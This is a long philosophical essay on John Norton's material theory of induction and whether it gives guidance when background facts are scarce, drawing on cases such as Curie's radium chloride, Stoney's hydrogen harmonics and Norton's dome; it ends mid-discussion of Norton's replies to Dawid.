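# Whether localist theories of induction give guidance when background facts are scarce

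## What does a localist theory of induction claim?

Inductive inference is reasoning whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson gives the example of people expecting a piece of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread has done so before. Scientists reason the same way when they infer a law from a few measurements. Most philosophers who have tried to explain what separates good inductive reasoning from bad have looked for general rules. Their model is deductive logic, where a valid pattern of argument stays valid whatever its subject.

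A localist theory of induction claims that an inductive inference is good because of some fact about the domain it concerns, and that there are no universal rules of induction. The main example is the material theory of induction. John Norton set out its first version in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) and has since written two long books on it. Critics find the theory unhelpful when background facts are lacking.

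Two inferences about the weather show the basic idea. From "past winters were snowy and future winters will be snowy" it follows that past winters were snowy. This inference is safe for any subject because it depends only on the word "and". Norton points out in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that the inference from "past winters were snowy" to "past and future winters are snowy" does well where the climate is stable and badly where it is warming. The wording is the same in both places, so how well the inference does depends on the local climate.

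The warrant of an inference is whatever makes it a good one. A warranting fact is the background fact that makes a given inductive inference good. Inductive risk is the chance that the conclusion is false even though the premises are true. Norton uses "induction" for any inference to a conclusion deductively stronger than its premises, and also for bare statements of how strongly one proposition supports another, such as a conditional probability. He treats support as a relation between propositions that holds or fails regardless of what anyone thinks, much as 5 + 7 = 12 is a relation between numbers.

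### Bismuth and wax

The 2003 paper opens with two inferences of identical form. One concludes that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Chemistry books routinely include inferences of the first kind, often from very few samples, but the second is fragile. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century logician, thought that anyone who could explain such differences "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

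Norton's explanation comes from chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. They may differ in shape or location, but they share the elemental nature that fixes the melting point, so one good measurement can support a conclusion about all bismuth. "Wax" is a family name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which are not uniform in this way, so even a hundred measurements of one wax tell us little about the next.

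The word "generally" is needed because some elements, such as sulfur, take more than one form, and the forms melt at different temperatures. The inference about bismuth therefore carries some inductive risk, but the source of that risk is known, and a chemist can investigate it.

Some inductions about wax can still be warranted. Suppose a merchant knows that every block in a warehouse came from one well-stirred vat. That fact would warrant an inference from one block to the rest of the warehouse, but not to wax in general. Warranting facts vary in scope, and each supports inferences only within its own scope.

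### Curie's radium chloride

Norton's fullest example is a single remark by Marie Curie. In her doctoral thesis, presented in Paris in June 1903, she described how she and Pierre Curie had extracted radium chloride from several tons of uranium ore residue. The final separation took several thousand crystallisations and yielded a few tenths of a gram. She wrote only a few sentences about the crystals, including the remark that barium chloride forms needles of exactly the same appearance, and she put no limit on the comparison. In 1913 the physicist Ernest Rutherford repeated the remark in a survey of radioactive substances as a general truth about radium salts.

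How could a few specks be evidence about all the radium chloride there would ever be? The specks also shared many properties that nobody would extend to every sample, such as being in Paris, having been prepared by Curie, and weighing less than half a gram each. Even the shape of a crystal is usually a poor property to generalize. Common salt, for example, normally forms cubes but can form octahedra in the presence of urea.

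In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton traces how mineralogists found that the property that does carry over is the crystallographic system, a family of shapes with the same arrangement of axes. Salt's cubes and octahedra both belong to the cubic system, which has three equal axes at right angles. Barium chloride belongs to the monoclinic system, which has three unequal axes, two of which meet at a slant. The search took about a century. In the decades around 1800, René Just Haüy, one of the founders of crystallography, proposed that every crystal is a stack of tiny identical blocks whose shape is characteristic of the substance. If he had been right, mineralogists could have deduced a substance's crystallographic system from one good sample. But his blocks did not always fill space when stacked, and some substances turned out to crystallise in more than one system, as carbon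 does in graphite and diamond. Chemists call this polymorphism. Mineralogists were left with the weaker principle that, generally, each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystallographic form.

That principle is the warranting fact for Curie's inference, and polymorphism is the main inductive risk. Curie reduced this risk by writing that radium chloride crystallises like barium chloride, without naming a crystal system. Her claim could still hold if a second form of radium chloride were discovered, provided that barium chloride had a matching one. Radium and barium are so alike chemically that separating them was the hard part of her work, and chemists already knew that such similar substances tend to form nearly identical crystals. The likeness could still have failed, but in 1907 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported measurements on the bromides of the two elements that supported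 it.

Curie did not write this argument down. Norton reconstructed it from what competent chemists of her day knew, and a reader may doubt that she went through every step. The theory does not require that she did, since it places the warrant in the facts about crystals and not in her reasoning. The case also shows the difference between scarce samples and scarce background facts, which are easy to confuse. Curie had very little radium chloride but an enormous amount of background chemistry to draw on.

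### Galileo and the fact of analogy

The same account applies to analogies. In its bare form, an argument from analogy starts from one feature that two systems share and concludes that they share another. Eighteenth-century investigators noticed that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with distance, and concluded that it too falls off with the square of the distance, which Coulomb's experiments confirmed. But anyone who concluded that whales have gills because they swim in the sea, as fish do, was wrong. Norton holds that a good argument from analogy depends on a fact of analogy, which is a warranting fact that covers both systems.

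His main illustration is Galileo's announcement in 1610 that there are mountains on the moon. Galileo could not see directly that they were mountains. As the moon waxed, he saw through his telescope bright points appear in the dark region ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and merge with the sunlit part. Mountain peaks on earth light up before the plains below them in the same way at sunrise.

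The reasoning has two steps of different kinds. The first establishes the fact of analogy, that the changing dark patches on the moon, like those on earth, are shadows that opaque bodies cast in light travelling in straight lines. Galileo's evidence was that the patches move, shrink and vanish as shadows do, and he set aside the larger dark areas that stay the same from day to day. This step is inductive, because some other process might in principle have produced the pattern. Galileo suggested that a layer of denser material might surround the moon, and Norton observes that such a layer, if it bent light strongly enough, could have made the bright points something like mirages.

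The second step uses geometry to apply the fact. A point that shines while the ground around it is dark must be high enough to catch a ray that grazes the surface at the edge of the sunlit region. If *R* is the moon's radius, *d* the length of the ray from that edge to the peak, and *h* the height of the peak, then (*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*², because the ray meets the radius at a right angle. Galileo saw some points light up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge. If *d* is *R*/10, *h* is about *R*/200, which is a few miles. Galileo put the highest mountain at four miles, which compares well with modern estimates.

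All the inductive risk therefore lies in the first step. Once the fact of analogy is established, the earth hardly matters. Galileo could have used a head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first; the earth was the example his readers knew. The fact of analogy also limits what we can infer about the moon from the earth. Some of the earth's mountains have ski resorts, but the resorts play no part in making the shadows, so the shadows on the moon are no evidence of ski resorts there.

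Without such a fact, the analogy does not support its conclusion. Physicists gave up absolute motion when they accepted relativity theory, and some people have concluded that we should give up absolute truth or absolute moral standards too. Norton replies that only the word "absolute" connects motion with morals here.

### Two slogans and a maxim

Norton sums up the theory in two slogans: "All induction is local" and "There are no universal rules for inductive inference." He means to defend induction, although the slogans sound sceptical out of context. He counts Curie's and Galileo's inferences as good, but holds that facts make them good, rather than rules.

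A local fact can be broad. The fact about chemical elements covers every element, and a broad enough fact can warrant a whole mathematical calculus. Norton accepts probabilities for games of chance, radioactive decay and matching DNA samples, because facts about those systems make probabilities appropriate. He objects to using them by default, where nobody has shown that the domain supports them.

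The word "generally", which appears in many warranting facts, also means different things in different domains. Ten tosses of a fair coin will generally not all be heads, and the exceptions occur on average once in 1,024 sets of ten tosses. Metallic elements are generally solid at room temperature, but this generalization has no expected failure rate over repeated trials, because there is only one periodic table.

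In practice, the two slogans mean that to learn a fact by induction, "we must already know a fact", as the 2003 paper puts it. Before Lavoisier and later chemists had sorted elements and compounds from mixtures, it was hard to tell which properties of a substance would recur in the next sample. Afterwards it was often easy, and the improvement did not come from a new rule of reasoning. Norton concludes that inductive risk is easier to control when it depends on a particular fact, because people can collect evidence about that fact, whereas the overall reliability of a very general rule is close to impossible to judge. Hume's problem of how to justify induction without arguing in a circle still arises, as the question of what supports the warranting facts. Norton answers that other facts support them, through further inductions of the sort that scientists make every day.

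The maxim needs careful reading, because Norton also holds that a fact can warrant an inference whether or not the reasoner is aware of it. Someone who generalised the melting point of bismuth with no notion of a chemical element would still have inferred well, but may have had no assurance of that. If two people make incompatible inferences from the same evidence, at most one of them has inferred well, and which one depends on the facts of the domain. In a note of March 2020, Norton conceded that his draft chapters had not sufficiently separated the question of which inductive inferences are good from the question of how anyone can know that a given one is. An inference is good if a true fact warrants it, but knowing that it is good requires knowing that fact. Norton grants that this knowledge can be hard to get, so people sometimes have to guess at the fact and investigate afterwards.

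Background facts are easily confused with knowledge of those facts. Peden, reviewing *The Material Theory of Induction*, says that good inductions rest on "context-specific background knowledge". This fairly describes how people use the theory, but Norton holds that inductions rest on the facts themselves.

### Other localists

Localism about induction predates Norton. The pragmatist philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished global from local justification in his first book, *Gambling with Truth*. *Evaluating Global and Local Theories of Induction* (1976) presents local justification as belonging to ordinary claims to knowledge and global justification as belonging to philosophical ones. A local justification may draw on observation reports, theoretical assumptions, and much of logic and mathematics.

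Levi's localism starts from what the inquirer already believes. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces this to Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom belief is a settled state that only a positive reason for doubt should disturb. People need not justify their present full beliefs to themselves, only changes in what they believe. In an example of Levi's that Olsson repeats, George W. Bush and his associates presumably took it as settled before the invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. On Levi's view they did not have to justify that belief to themselves, though Olsson adds that they arguably had to justify it to the public and the United Nations. On Norton's theory, an inference that needed those weapons as its warranting fact had no warrant, however firmly anyone held the belief, because there were no such weapons. Everyone has beliefs, so Levi's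 inquirer always has some background to reason from, but on Norton's theory that background may include nothing that can warrant an inference.

Bogdan (1976), in *Hume and the Problem of Local Induction*, ties induction to a body of theory and to a particular inquiry. He argues that things are similar only in certain respects, and that picking out those respects requires a point of view and some problem or interest. Norton would accept much of this, as the history of crystallography suggests. But Bogdan makes induction relative to what an inquirer wants to find out, whereas for Norton the facts that warrant an induction hold regardless of what anyone wants to know.

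*No Model, No Inference*, the title of a paper by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, is the best-known slogan after Norton's own. The paper addresses a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect an emerald first examined after that date to be green rather than blue. Sober treats the puzzle in Bayesian terms, using probabilities that change as evidence comes in. The local element is the model, the background assumptions that connect the emeralds already seen with the rest. Without a model, the observations favour neither prediction.

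This is close to Norton's view, but the two differ on probability. Peden notes that a Bayesian can let the starting probabilities vary with local background knowledge, but the rules for combining and revising them stay the same everywhere. Norton holds that those rules need a separate warranting fact in each domain where someone wants to use them.

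## What is the objection, and what kind of guidance does it ask for?

Marie Curie could generalise from a few specks of radium chloride because mineralogists had spent a century finding out which properties of a crystal carry over to the next sample. Many people who have to reason inductively have no such background to draw on. If facts about a domain make inductions good, and nobody knows those facts, a localist theory of induction seems to be of little use just where people most want help. In steps, the objection is:

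1. An inductive inference is good only if some fact about its domain warrants it.
2. A person can tell that an inference is good only if they know the warranting fact, or at least have good reason to believe it.
3. In some domains nobody knows the relevant facts or has good reason to believe them.
4. So in those domains a localist theory cannot help anyone to tell which inferences are good.
5. A satisfactory theory of induction helps people to tell good inferences from bad ones, including where they know little.
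6. So a localist theory of induction is not satisfactory.

Step 1 is Norton's central claim. He also accepts step 2, writing in *Author's responses* (2020) that to know that an inference is good, "we must be assured of the truth of the appropriate warranting fact". Step 3 is hard to deny. The dispute is therefore about how much help, and what kind, a theory of induction should give.

A theory of what makes mushrooms poisonous can be correct without helping a walker decide which ones to eat, and nobody counts this as a fault. Perhaps a theory of induction should be judged the same way, but it is natural to ask more of it, because the walker has to use induction to find out which mushrooms are poisonous.

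### Four ways to be short of a fact

Step 3 covers several situations. In the simplest, the fact is settled but unknown. The archaeologist Christopher Donnan studied odd marks on the necks of clay pots made by the Moche of ancient Peru. He learned that present-day potters in the region use similar marks to identify their own pots when several potters share a kiln. The inference from these potters to the Moche is good if the purpose of such marks stayed the same over the centuries between, but nobody now knows whether it did. Donnan suggested that the Moche marks had this purpose only as a possible explanation, to test when more evidence turned up.

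Sometimes experts disagree about the relevant background fact. Theory predicts that black holes give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, which nobody can detect from Earth. Physicists have looked for its counterpart in laboratory systems that mimic black holes. Their findings bear on real black holes only if the two kinds of system are alike in the respects that matter for the radiation. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, the philosopher Paul Bartha (2022) reports no consensus on whether such experiments confirm anything about real black holes.

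A fact can also be too vague to support the inference. Shamans among the San people of southern Africa use certain motifs to represent religious ideas and hallucinations, and archaeologists have drawn on this to interpret similar motifs in European cave art more than 20,000 years old. People probably do sometimes use motifs in this way, but that fact is too broad to show that the cave painters did. It is hard to find a narrower statement that covers both peoples and that anyone has reason to believe.

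Finally, the fact may not be settled yet, because the system does not exist. Suppose a shipyard wants to know how much resistance the water will offer to its next ship, but has not chosen a hull. No investigation could find the answer, because it depends on a choice that nobody has made. Once the yard has drawings, it can use Froude's law to predict the resistance before the ship is built. In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude showed how to make such predictions from a small model of the same shape. The model and the ship must have the same value of *v*/√(*gl*), where *v* is the speed, *l* the length of the hull and *g* the strength of gravity. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship therefore has to move at one fifth of the ship's speed. The part of the resistance due to waves and eddies is then 25³, or 15,625, times as great for the ship as for the model.

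Further research may uncover an unknown fact, settle a dispute or make a vague claim more precise, but it cannot discover the result of a decision that nobody has made.

### Bartha's three problem cases

Bartha has pressed the objection hardest for analogies. He agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule for them, and he thinks Norton's account of Galileo and the mountains on the moon is right, but he questions how many other cases the account fits. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Bartha argues that people use analogies to decide which conjectures are worth exploring, so a theory of analogy should help them decide before anyone knows how the conjectures will turn out. He thinks Norton shares this aim, because Norton recommends his own approach partly for turning our attention from formal principles to facts.

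For Norton's account to work as it does with Galileo, the inquirer must be able to identify the fact of analogy, must have support for it that does not come from the analogy itself, and must use it as a step towards some further conclusion. Bartha describes three problem cases in which one or more of these conditions fails:

- There is no clear fact of analogy.
- Someone has identified a fact of analogy, but there is no independent support for it.
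- The fact of analogy is too vague to support any inference.

The cave art is his example of vagueness, and his example of a missing fact of analogy comes from mathematics. A median of a triangle joins a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, and the three medians of any triangle meet at one point. A tetrahedron is a solid with four triangular faces, and its medians join each corner to the centre of the opposite face. A student might guess by analogy that these four lines also meet at one point. The guess is correct, and a general theorem covers triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions. But the student does not know this theorem when she makes the guess, and she would not need the analogy if she did.

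Bartha concludes that the fact of analogy is often what the reasoning aims to find, rather than what drives it. The student suspects that some general truth covers both figures, and the analogy leads her towards it. He thinks we should judge such an analogy by asking whether anything we know stands in the way of a general truth of that kind, and he has developed a test based on this question.

The student in his example could just as well have started from the altitudes of a triangle, the lines from each corner at right angles to the opposite side. These also meet at one point (if we extend them far enough), but the four altitudes of a tetrahedron usually do not. Before anyone looks into the proofs, the guess about altitudes seems as reasonable as the guess about medians. So either both guesses were reasonable, in which case being reasonable has little to do with being right, or the student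 could have found a difference between them.

In his 2022 paper, Bartha extended the complaint to things we cannot observe, such as black holes and the distant past. Norton advises anyone who doubts an analogy to investigate the fact behind it. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* concludes that where nobody can investigate the target, the material theory has "little to offer" in settling disagreements about how strong the analogy is.

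### Warrant and discovery

Norton replies to Bartha that his theory is about what makes an analogical inference good, and was never about how scientists find good analogies. On his account, an analogical inference is good when there is a true fact of analogy strong enough to support it. He agrees with almost everything Bartha says about how scientists find good analogies, including that a fact of analogy may become explicit only at the end of an inquiry.

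With the question narrowed in this way, Norton finds the three problem cases easy. If there is no fact of analogy, the inference is an inductive fallacy. If there is one, the inference is good whether or not the scientist can identify it. A proposed fact of analogy that is false or too vague warrants nothing. Norton applies his theory only to empirical science, but the same verdicts would carry over to mathematics. By those verdicts, the general theorem warranted the guess about medians all along, and nothing warranted the guess about altitudes.

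He defends the idea of an unknown warrant by comparing induction with deduction. Many scientists reason validly without being able to name a rule of deductive logic, and physicists add up infinitely many probabilities without knowing which axiom allows it. The comparison is fair as far as warrant goes, but it is less helpful to someone in doubt. Someone who has never heard of *modus ponens* can usually see, on thinking it over, that "the streets are wet" follows from "if it has rained, the streets are wet" and "it has rained", but an archaeologist cannot work out just by thinking whether the Moche marked their pots for the same reason as modern potters.

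Benjamin Genta raises a related difficulty in *How to think about analogical inferences* (2020). As Norton reports it, Genta objects that any number of different facts of analogy might lie behind a single inference, and that the material theory gives us no way to choose between them or to separate good ones from bad. Norton answers that the warranting fact must be true, that many of the candidates are false, and that finding out which are true is ordinary inductive work. He advises scientists to "seek truths". Those who want to draw an analogy between two domains should learn as much as possible about what the domains have in common, which will help them more than thinking about the general form of similarity.

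Countless truths apply to any two systems, so an inquirer can't pick out the right candidate by truth alone. For example, the earth and the moon are both older than Galileo, but that doesn't help show that the moon has mountains. Norton also requires, in his book, that the fact of analogy state some property of the target system that is sufficient to warrant the inference. An inquirer can often check this without new evidence by asking what would follow if the candidate were true. This check shortens Genta's list, but the remaining candidates have to be tested in the laboratory or the archive. Norton offers no advice on which of them to test first, or on what to think of the analogy until the results are in.

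### Does the theory waver between facts and knowledge?

In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Patrick Skeels argues that Norton has two material theories of induction. Norton writes in some passages that a fact justifies an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it, and in others that the scientist must already know the fact. Skeels calls these the fact version and the knowledge version, and he worries that Norton is "vacillating between two substantially different views". Thomas Kelly had already noticed the discrepancy in 2010, and thought that Norton must mean knowledge. He argued that if the existence of a suitable fact were enough, anyone who happened to live in a world suited to induction would be reasoning well, including people who follow the universal rules that Norton rejects.

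Skeels's main target is Norton's answer to Hume's problem, but one of his arguments bears directly on guidance. Suppose the fact version is right and a scientist does not know whether the warranting fact holds. She must choose between making the inference without recognising it as justified and not making it. Skeels calls this choice "Norton's Decision". The fact version does not settle it, because what justifies the inference has no connection with anything she can take into account.

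Norton replies that one theory answers both of the questions he had earlier failed to separate: which inferences are good, and how anyone can know that a given inference is good. Both answers rely on the same fact, but the second also requires someone to know it. He found only one sentence in his 2003 paper where he had confused the two points. He wrote that our belief in a method's reliability underwrites an inference, but meant that the reliability itself does.

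The distinction between what makes an inference good and how anyone can know that it is good answers the charge that the theory wavers. Physicians similarly separate what makes a drug safe from how anyone can know that it is safe, and this doesn't commit them to two theories. Norton sometimes blurs the distinction, however. He tells Bartha that an analogy is a fallacy if its fact of analogy is "not justifiable", but on his own account a lack of justification should only prevent people from knowing whether the analogy is good.

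Skeels's scientist still has no answer, however. Norton replies that nothing in the theory stops her from finding the warranting fact, and that she can trace it through the network of mutually supporting results that makes up a mature science. This is good advice for a chemist who wonders about the melting point of bismuth, but it does not help a scientist whose field has no such network yet.

### Hydrogen's spectral lines in 1871

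Bartha and Norton both discuss a case of this kind. Hydrogen glowing in an electrical discharge gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines, four of which are easy to see. Around 1870 nobody could explain them. The physicists George Gabriel Stokes and George Johnston Stoney suggested a comparison with sound. A stretched string vibrates at a lowest frequency, called the fundamental, and at whole-number multiples of it, called harmonics. If something inside a hydrogen molecule vibrates the same way, the frequencies of the lines should also be whole-number multiples of a single fundamental. In 1871 Stoney announced that three of the visible lines (red, blue-green and violet) are the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of one fundamental.

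The comparison turned out to be wrong. As Niels Bohr proposed in 1913, each spectral line comes from an atom jumping between two energy levels, which is quite unlike the vibration of a string. For Norton, the inference was a fallacy because the supposed fact of analogy is false. Bartha had complained that Norton's account gives the inference no warrant, and Norton agrees, writing, "That is just as it should be."

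Bartha thinks this misdescribes what the physicists were doing. The analogy was their only evidence that hydrogen behaves like a vibrating string or a tuning fork, so they could not have used that claim as an established step towards whole-number ratios. He suggests that the claim was their conclusion, which they put forward as a serious possibility, and that they searched for ratios to test it. But he thinks, as he had suggested in a 2010 book, that the argument had some plausibility at first but does not survive close scrutiny. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* gives the reasons: many of the expected lines are missing, and 20, 27 and 32 are not simple numbers.

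A physicist of 1871 had good evidence that light is a wave, and had very exact measurements of hydrogen's four visible lines by the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström. Stoney had argued that the lines come from regular motions inside each molecule rather than from the irregular flights and collisions of molecules in the gas. All this gave some support to the idea that hydrogen's lines come from some sort of vibration, but that idea is too vague to predict whole-number ratios. Strings have overtones at whole-number multiples of the fundamental, while bells, drums and tuning forks generally do not. To predict the ratios, the physicist had to suppose that a molecule vibrates as a string does, and he had no evidence for this beyond the analogy itself.

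More than a decade later, little had improved. Chemistry World quotes the physicist Arthur Schuster, who told the British Association in 1882 that "a great deal more" was known about the forces that produce sound vibrations than about those that produce light vibrations. Even with sound, he added, the best mathematician could not work out the shape of a bell from the notes it gives.

The physicist of 1871 could, however, have found reasons for doubt by calculation. The fourth visible line lies between the blue-green and violet lines, and its frequency is about 30.24 times Stoney's fundamental, which is not a whole number. One could attribute this line to a second vibration in the molecule, but then the analogy explains less. A string that sounds its 20th and 27th harmonics would also normally sound some of those in between. Lines at harmonics 21 to 26 would all be visible, but the series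 to which the four lines belong has none at those frequencies.

In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found the formula that the lines obey. Their frequencies are proportional to 1 − 4/*m*², where *m* is 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the four visible lines. This gives 5/9, 3/4, 21/25 and 8/9, which become 20, 27, 30.24 and 32 when multiplied by 36. Stoney's ratios were therefore exact and not accidental, although they had nothing to do with strings.

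Balmer's formula also exposes a weakness in one of Bartha's descriptions of the test. In his 2020 paper, he wrote that the analogy stayed viable until there was convincing evidence that the frequencies could not be put in whole-number ratios. No such evidence could have appeared, because every frequency the formula gives is a fraction of the same quantity, and any set of such fractions stands in whole-number ratios if we allow large enough numbers. The four visible lines, for example, are the 500th, 675th, 756th and 800th harmonics of a much lower fundamental. The analogy could have failed only the stricter test in his later paper, which requires simple ratios and no missing lines.

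Norton's verdict on the case is correct, but nobody in 1871 could have reached it the way he does. If molecules had vibrated like strings, the same reasoning from the same measurements would have been good. The word "fallacy" is therefore misleading. It suggests a mistake that a more careful reasoner would have avoided, since a fallacy in deductive logic can usually be found by examining the argument alone.

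There may also be less disagreement than either philosopher supposes, because they are judging different conclusions. Norton asks whether the analogy supported the claim that hydrogen's lines are harmonics, while Bartha asks whether it made the claim plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "plausible". A plausible claim may have some degree of probability, or it may have passed a first screening and deserve a closer look. Norton could agree that the harmonics deserved a closer look. If Bartha means that the analogy made them probable to some degree, Norton will want to know which fact about hydrogen allowed it to do so, and the only candidate in 1871 was the vague idea of some kind of vibration.

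### Four things that guidance can mean

The guidance demanded in step 5 of the objection can be a verdict on an inference, or advice on what to believe now, what to investigate next, or what to do. A theory may give one of these without the others.

Norton's theory supplies verdicts in the sense that it specifies what they depend on. People can apply it directly when they know the warranting fact, as with bismuth, and can still reach a conditional verdict when they do not. For example, a physicist in 1871 could have said that the inference to whole-number ratios is good if hydrogen molecules vibrate like strings, but not if they vibrate like bells. A conditional verdict is useful because it identifies exactly which claim the inference depends on, although it does not establish whether that claim is true.

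Norton's replies give less guidance on what to believe now. He says he intends his theory as a guide to belief, and he connects it to belief through a principle he regards as close to a truism. If we are justified in believing some propositions, and they strongly support a conclusion, then we are justified in believing the conclusion. But to apply the principle, people must be able to tell that the support is strong, which on Norton's account means knowing the warranting fact. His replies to Bartha, Genta and Skeels do not settle whether a physicist who lacked that fact should have thought the harmonics unlikely, given them middling confidence, or had no opinion about them.

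Norton has more to offer on what to investigate. Together with the conditional verdict, "seek truths" becomes fairly specific advice. The physicist should look for evidence about how molecules vibrate rather than just collect more ratios, which other mechanisms might also produce. He may also adopt the string-like vibration as a provisional hypothesis, which he assumes without support so that it can serve as the warranting fact. But in 1871 nobody could examine the inside of a molecule. The acoustical analogy gave physicists something they could do at once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how for years they searched the spectra for groups of lines with harmonic patterns. Bartha is right that a theory of analogy should address choices like this. Norton regards them as part of discovery and leaves them to others. His advice is also of little use to the shipyard that has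 not chosen a hull, because there is no truth yet for it to seek.

Little was at stake in hydrogen's spectral lines, so nobody had to act on the analogy before the evidence was in. People did have to decide in advance whether to test the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, and one fear was that the explosion might set off a chain reaction and destroy the planet. Norton uses this example in his reply to the philosopher Julian Reiss, who had argued that ethical values have a part in inductive inference. Norton writes that how strongly the evidence of the time supported the fear depended on the physics of neutrons and nuclei, which is the same however alarmed we are. Our alarm properly affects what we do about a given degree of support. Norton has no rule for how much support should be enough to stop a test.

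## Can an induction be good when almost nothing is known in the background?

The physicists of 1871 knew very little about the inside of a molecule, but their case is a poor test of Norton's theory because nobody now defends the inference to harmonics. A better test would be an induction that seems plainly reasonable even though the person making it has almost no background facts. If there are such inductions, it is hard to see how facts about the domain could make them good.

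Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, drew attention to inductions made with almost no background knowledge. His greater trust in the *Wall Street Journal* than in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, rests by contrast on what he knows about the two papers. Everyone agrees that some inductions depend on local knowledge in this way, but a traditional philosopher will think that the advice to trust one paper more derives from much broader principles, which hold for any subject. On that view, the deep questions about induction arise when people lack local knowledge and some conclusions still seem better supported than others. Kelly finds Norton's theory attractive in several respects, but he warns against dismissing such cases as fictions. He cites the philosopher Marc Lange, who found examples in astronomy and in macroecology, the study of large-scale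 patterns among species. Lange thought the scientists had rightly extended the patterns they saw, in contexts that were "remarkably theoretically barren".

Historical cases are hard to judge, because real investigators always know something. Babylonian astronomers, for example, found that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years without having a physical theory of eclipses. But they had centuries of records showing how regular the sky is, and a localist can say that this regularity warranted their predictions. For a cleaner test we need a case in which we can list everything in the background, and Norton had already invented one for another purpose.

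### The dome

Norton's dome is a thought experiment that shows that Newton's laws do not always determine what happens next. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a perfectly smooth, rigid dome, the same on all sides, with a point mass (an object that has mass but no size) at rest exactly on the top. Let *r* be the distance from the top, measured along the surface, and *g* the strength of gravity. At distance *r*, the surface lies below the top by

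*h* = 2*r*√*r* / (3*g*).

The slope of the surface at that distance is √*r*/*g*. The force along the surface on a unit mass is *g* times the slope, or √*r*. By Newton's second law, the acceleration is therefore also √*r*.

One solution of this equation is that *r* stays at zero, so the mass rests on the top for ever. But there is another solution for every time *T* we care to choose. The mass rests until *T* and then slides off in some direction, with

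*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144.

Its acceleration is then (*t* − *T*)²/12, which is the square root of *r*, as the equation requires. If we measure in metres and seconds, the mass is about 7 millimetres from the top one second after *T*, and about 56 centimetres from it after three seconds.

Nothing pushes the mass at *T*. At that moment, the last moment of rest, the force and the acceleration are both zero, and there is no first moment of motion at which a cause could act. The result is easier to accept in reverse. If someone sends the mass up the dome at exactly the right speed, it reaches the top after a finite time and stops there. On an ordinary rounded dome, it would slow down so much near the top that it would never arrive. Newton's laws allow any such motion to run backwards, so a mass that can come to rest on the top can also leave it from rest.

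No real object could behave like this. Norton notes that quantum mechanics rules out putting a mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest. Even in Newtonian physics, the mass must have no size. Chen and Kuo (2026) proved in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* that a rigid ball at rest on the top stays there for ever, however small it is, because its centre follows a more gently rounded path than the surface. The artificiality doesn't trouble Norton, since he uses the dome to explore Newton's theory rather than the world. It even helps in testing a theory of induction, because the whole background fits into one short equation.

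That background gives no probabilities for the different values of *T*. In *There are No Universal Rules for Induction*, presented at a conference in 2008, Norton compares the dome with a radioactive atom. The probability that an atom decays within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is a time constant that depends on the kind of atom. An atom that has lasted a century is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. This law might seem to suit the dome too, because nothing about the mass changes while it waits. Physics fixes τ for an atom, but nothing in the description of the dome fixes it for the mass, so anyone applying the law has to choose a value. The choice makes an enormous difference, as two examples in Norton's chapter *Indeterministic Physical Systems* (2021) show. If τ is a millisecond, the mass has a 99.9% chance of leaving within about 7 milliseconds, and if τ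 is a thousand years, it has only a one in a thousand chance of leaving in the first year.

Spreading the probability evenly over all times doesn't work either. There are infinitely many one-second intervals, so if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. An even spread would also make a departure between two and four seconds twice as probable as one between one and two seconds, which does not follow from Newton's laws. Norton concludes that the background settles only which outcomes are necessary, possible or impossible. For any particular interval, it gives neutral support to the claim that the mass will leave then, favouring neither the claim nor its negation.

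### Dawid's 16.8 seconds

The philosopher Richard Dawid turned the dome against its inventor. Suppose that we could somehow build a hundred of these domes, and that on every one of them the mass slid off after exactly 16.8 seconds. Most of us would expect the same on the next dome. William Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, raises the number to 20,000 trials, to make the expectation stronger, and reconstructs Dawid's argument roughly as follows:

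1. To be justified in expecting 16.8 seconds next time, we must have inferred a pattern from the trials so far.
2. On Norton's theory, only a local background fact can justify such an inference.
3. The only background in this case is the physics of the dome.
4. That physics does not favour 16.8 seconds over any other time.
5. So, if Norton's theory is correct, we are not justified in expecting 16.8 seconds next time.
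6. But we can be justified in expecting it.
7. So Norton's theory is not correct.

Dawid does not deny that many inductions work as Norton describes, but he wants to leave a small place for what he calls "raw induction", which extends a pattern without any fact to license it. Even a few such inductions would refute the slogan that all induction is local.

Norton also can't dismiss the example on the grounds that such domes don't exist. Peden points out that the objection depends on the scarcity of background facts, and that scientists often work with models that specify only what is possible. One example from economics is the Mundell–Fleming model, which concerns small countries that trade freely with the rest of the world. According to the model, the government of such a country can sustain any two of these policies, but not all three: controlling monetary conditions at home, controlling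 the exchange rate, and letting capital cross its borders freely. The model doesn't predict which two the government will choose. Peden admits that the comparison is imperfect, since economists never meant the model to be a complete description of a country. An economist who wants to predict a government's choice can look at its history and politics, whereas Dawid's experimenter has no other information to use.

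### Norton's two answers

Norton's first published response, *The Dome Cam* (2018), was a joke. He announced that he had set masses on two domes and pointed a webcam at them, and that neither had moved in the first 16.8 seconds. He added that viewers would have to be patient, because Newton's laws equally allow the motion to begin after a year or a millennium.

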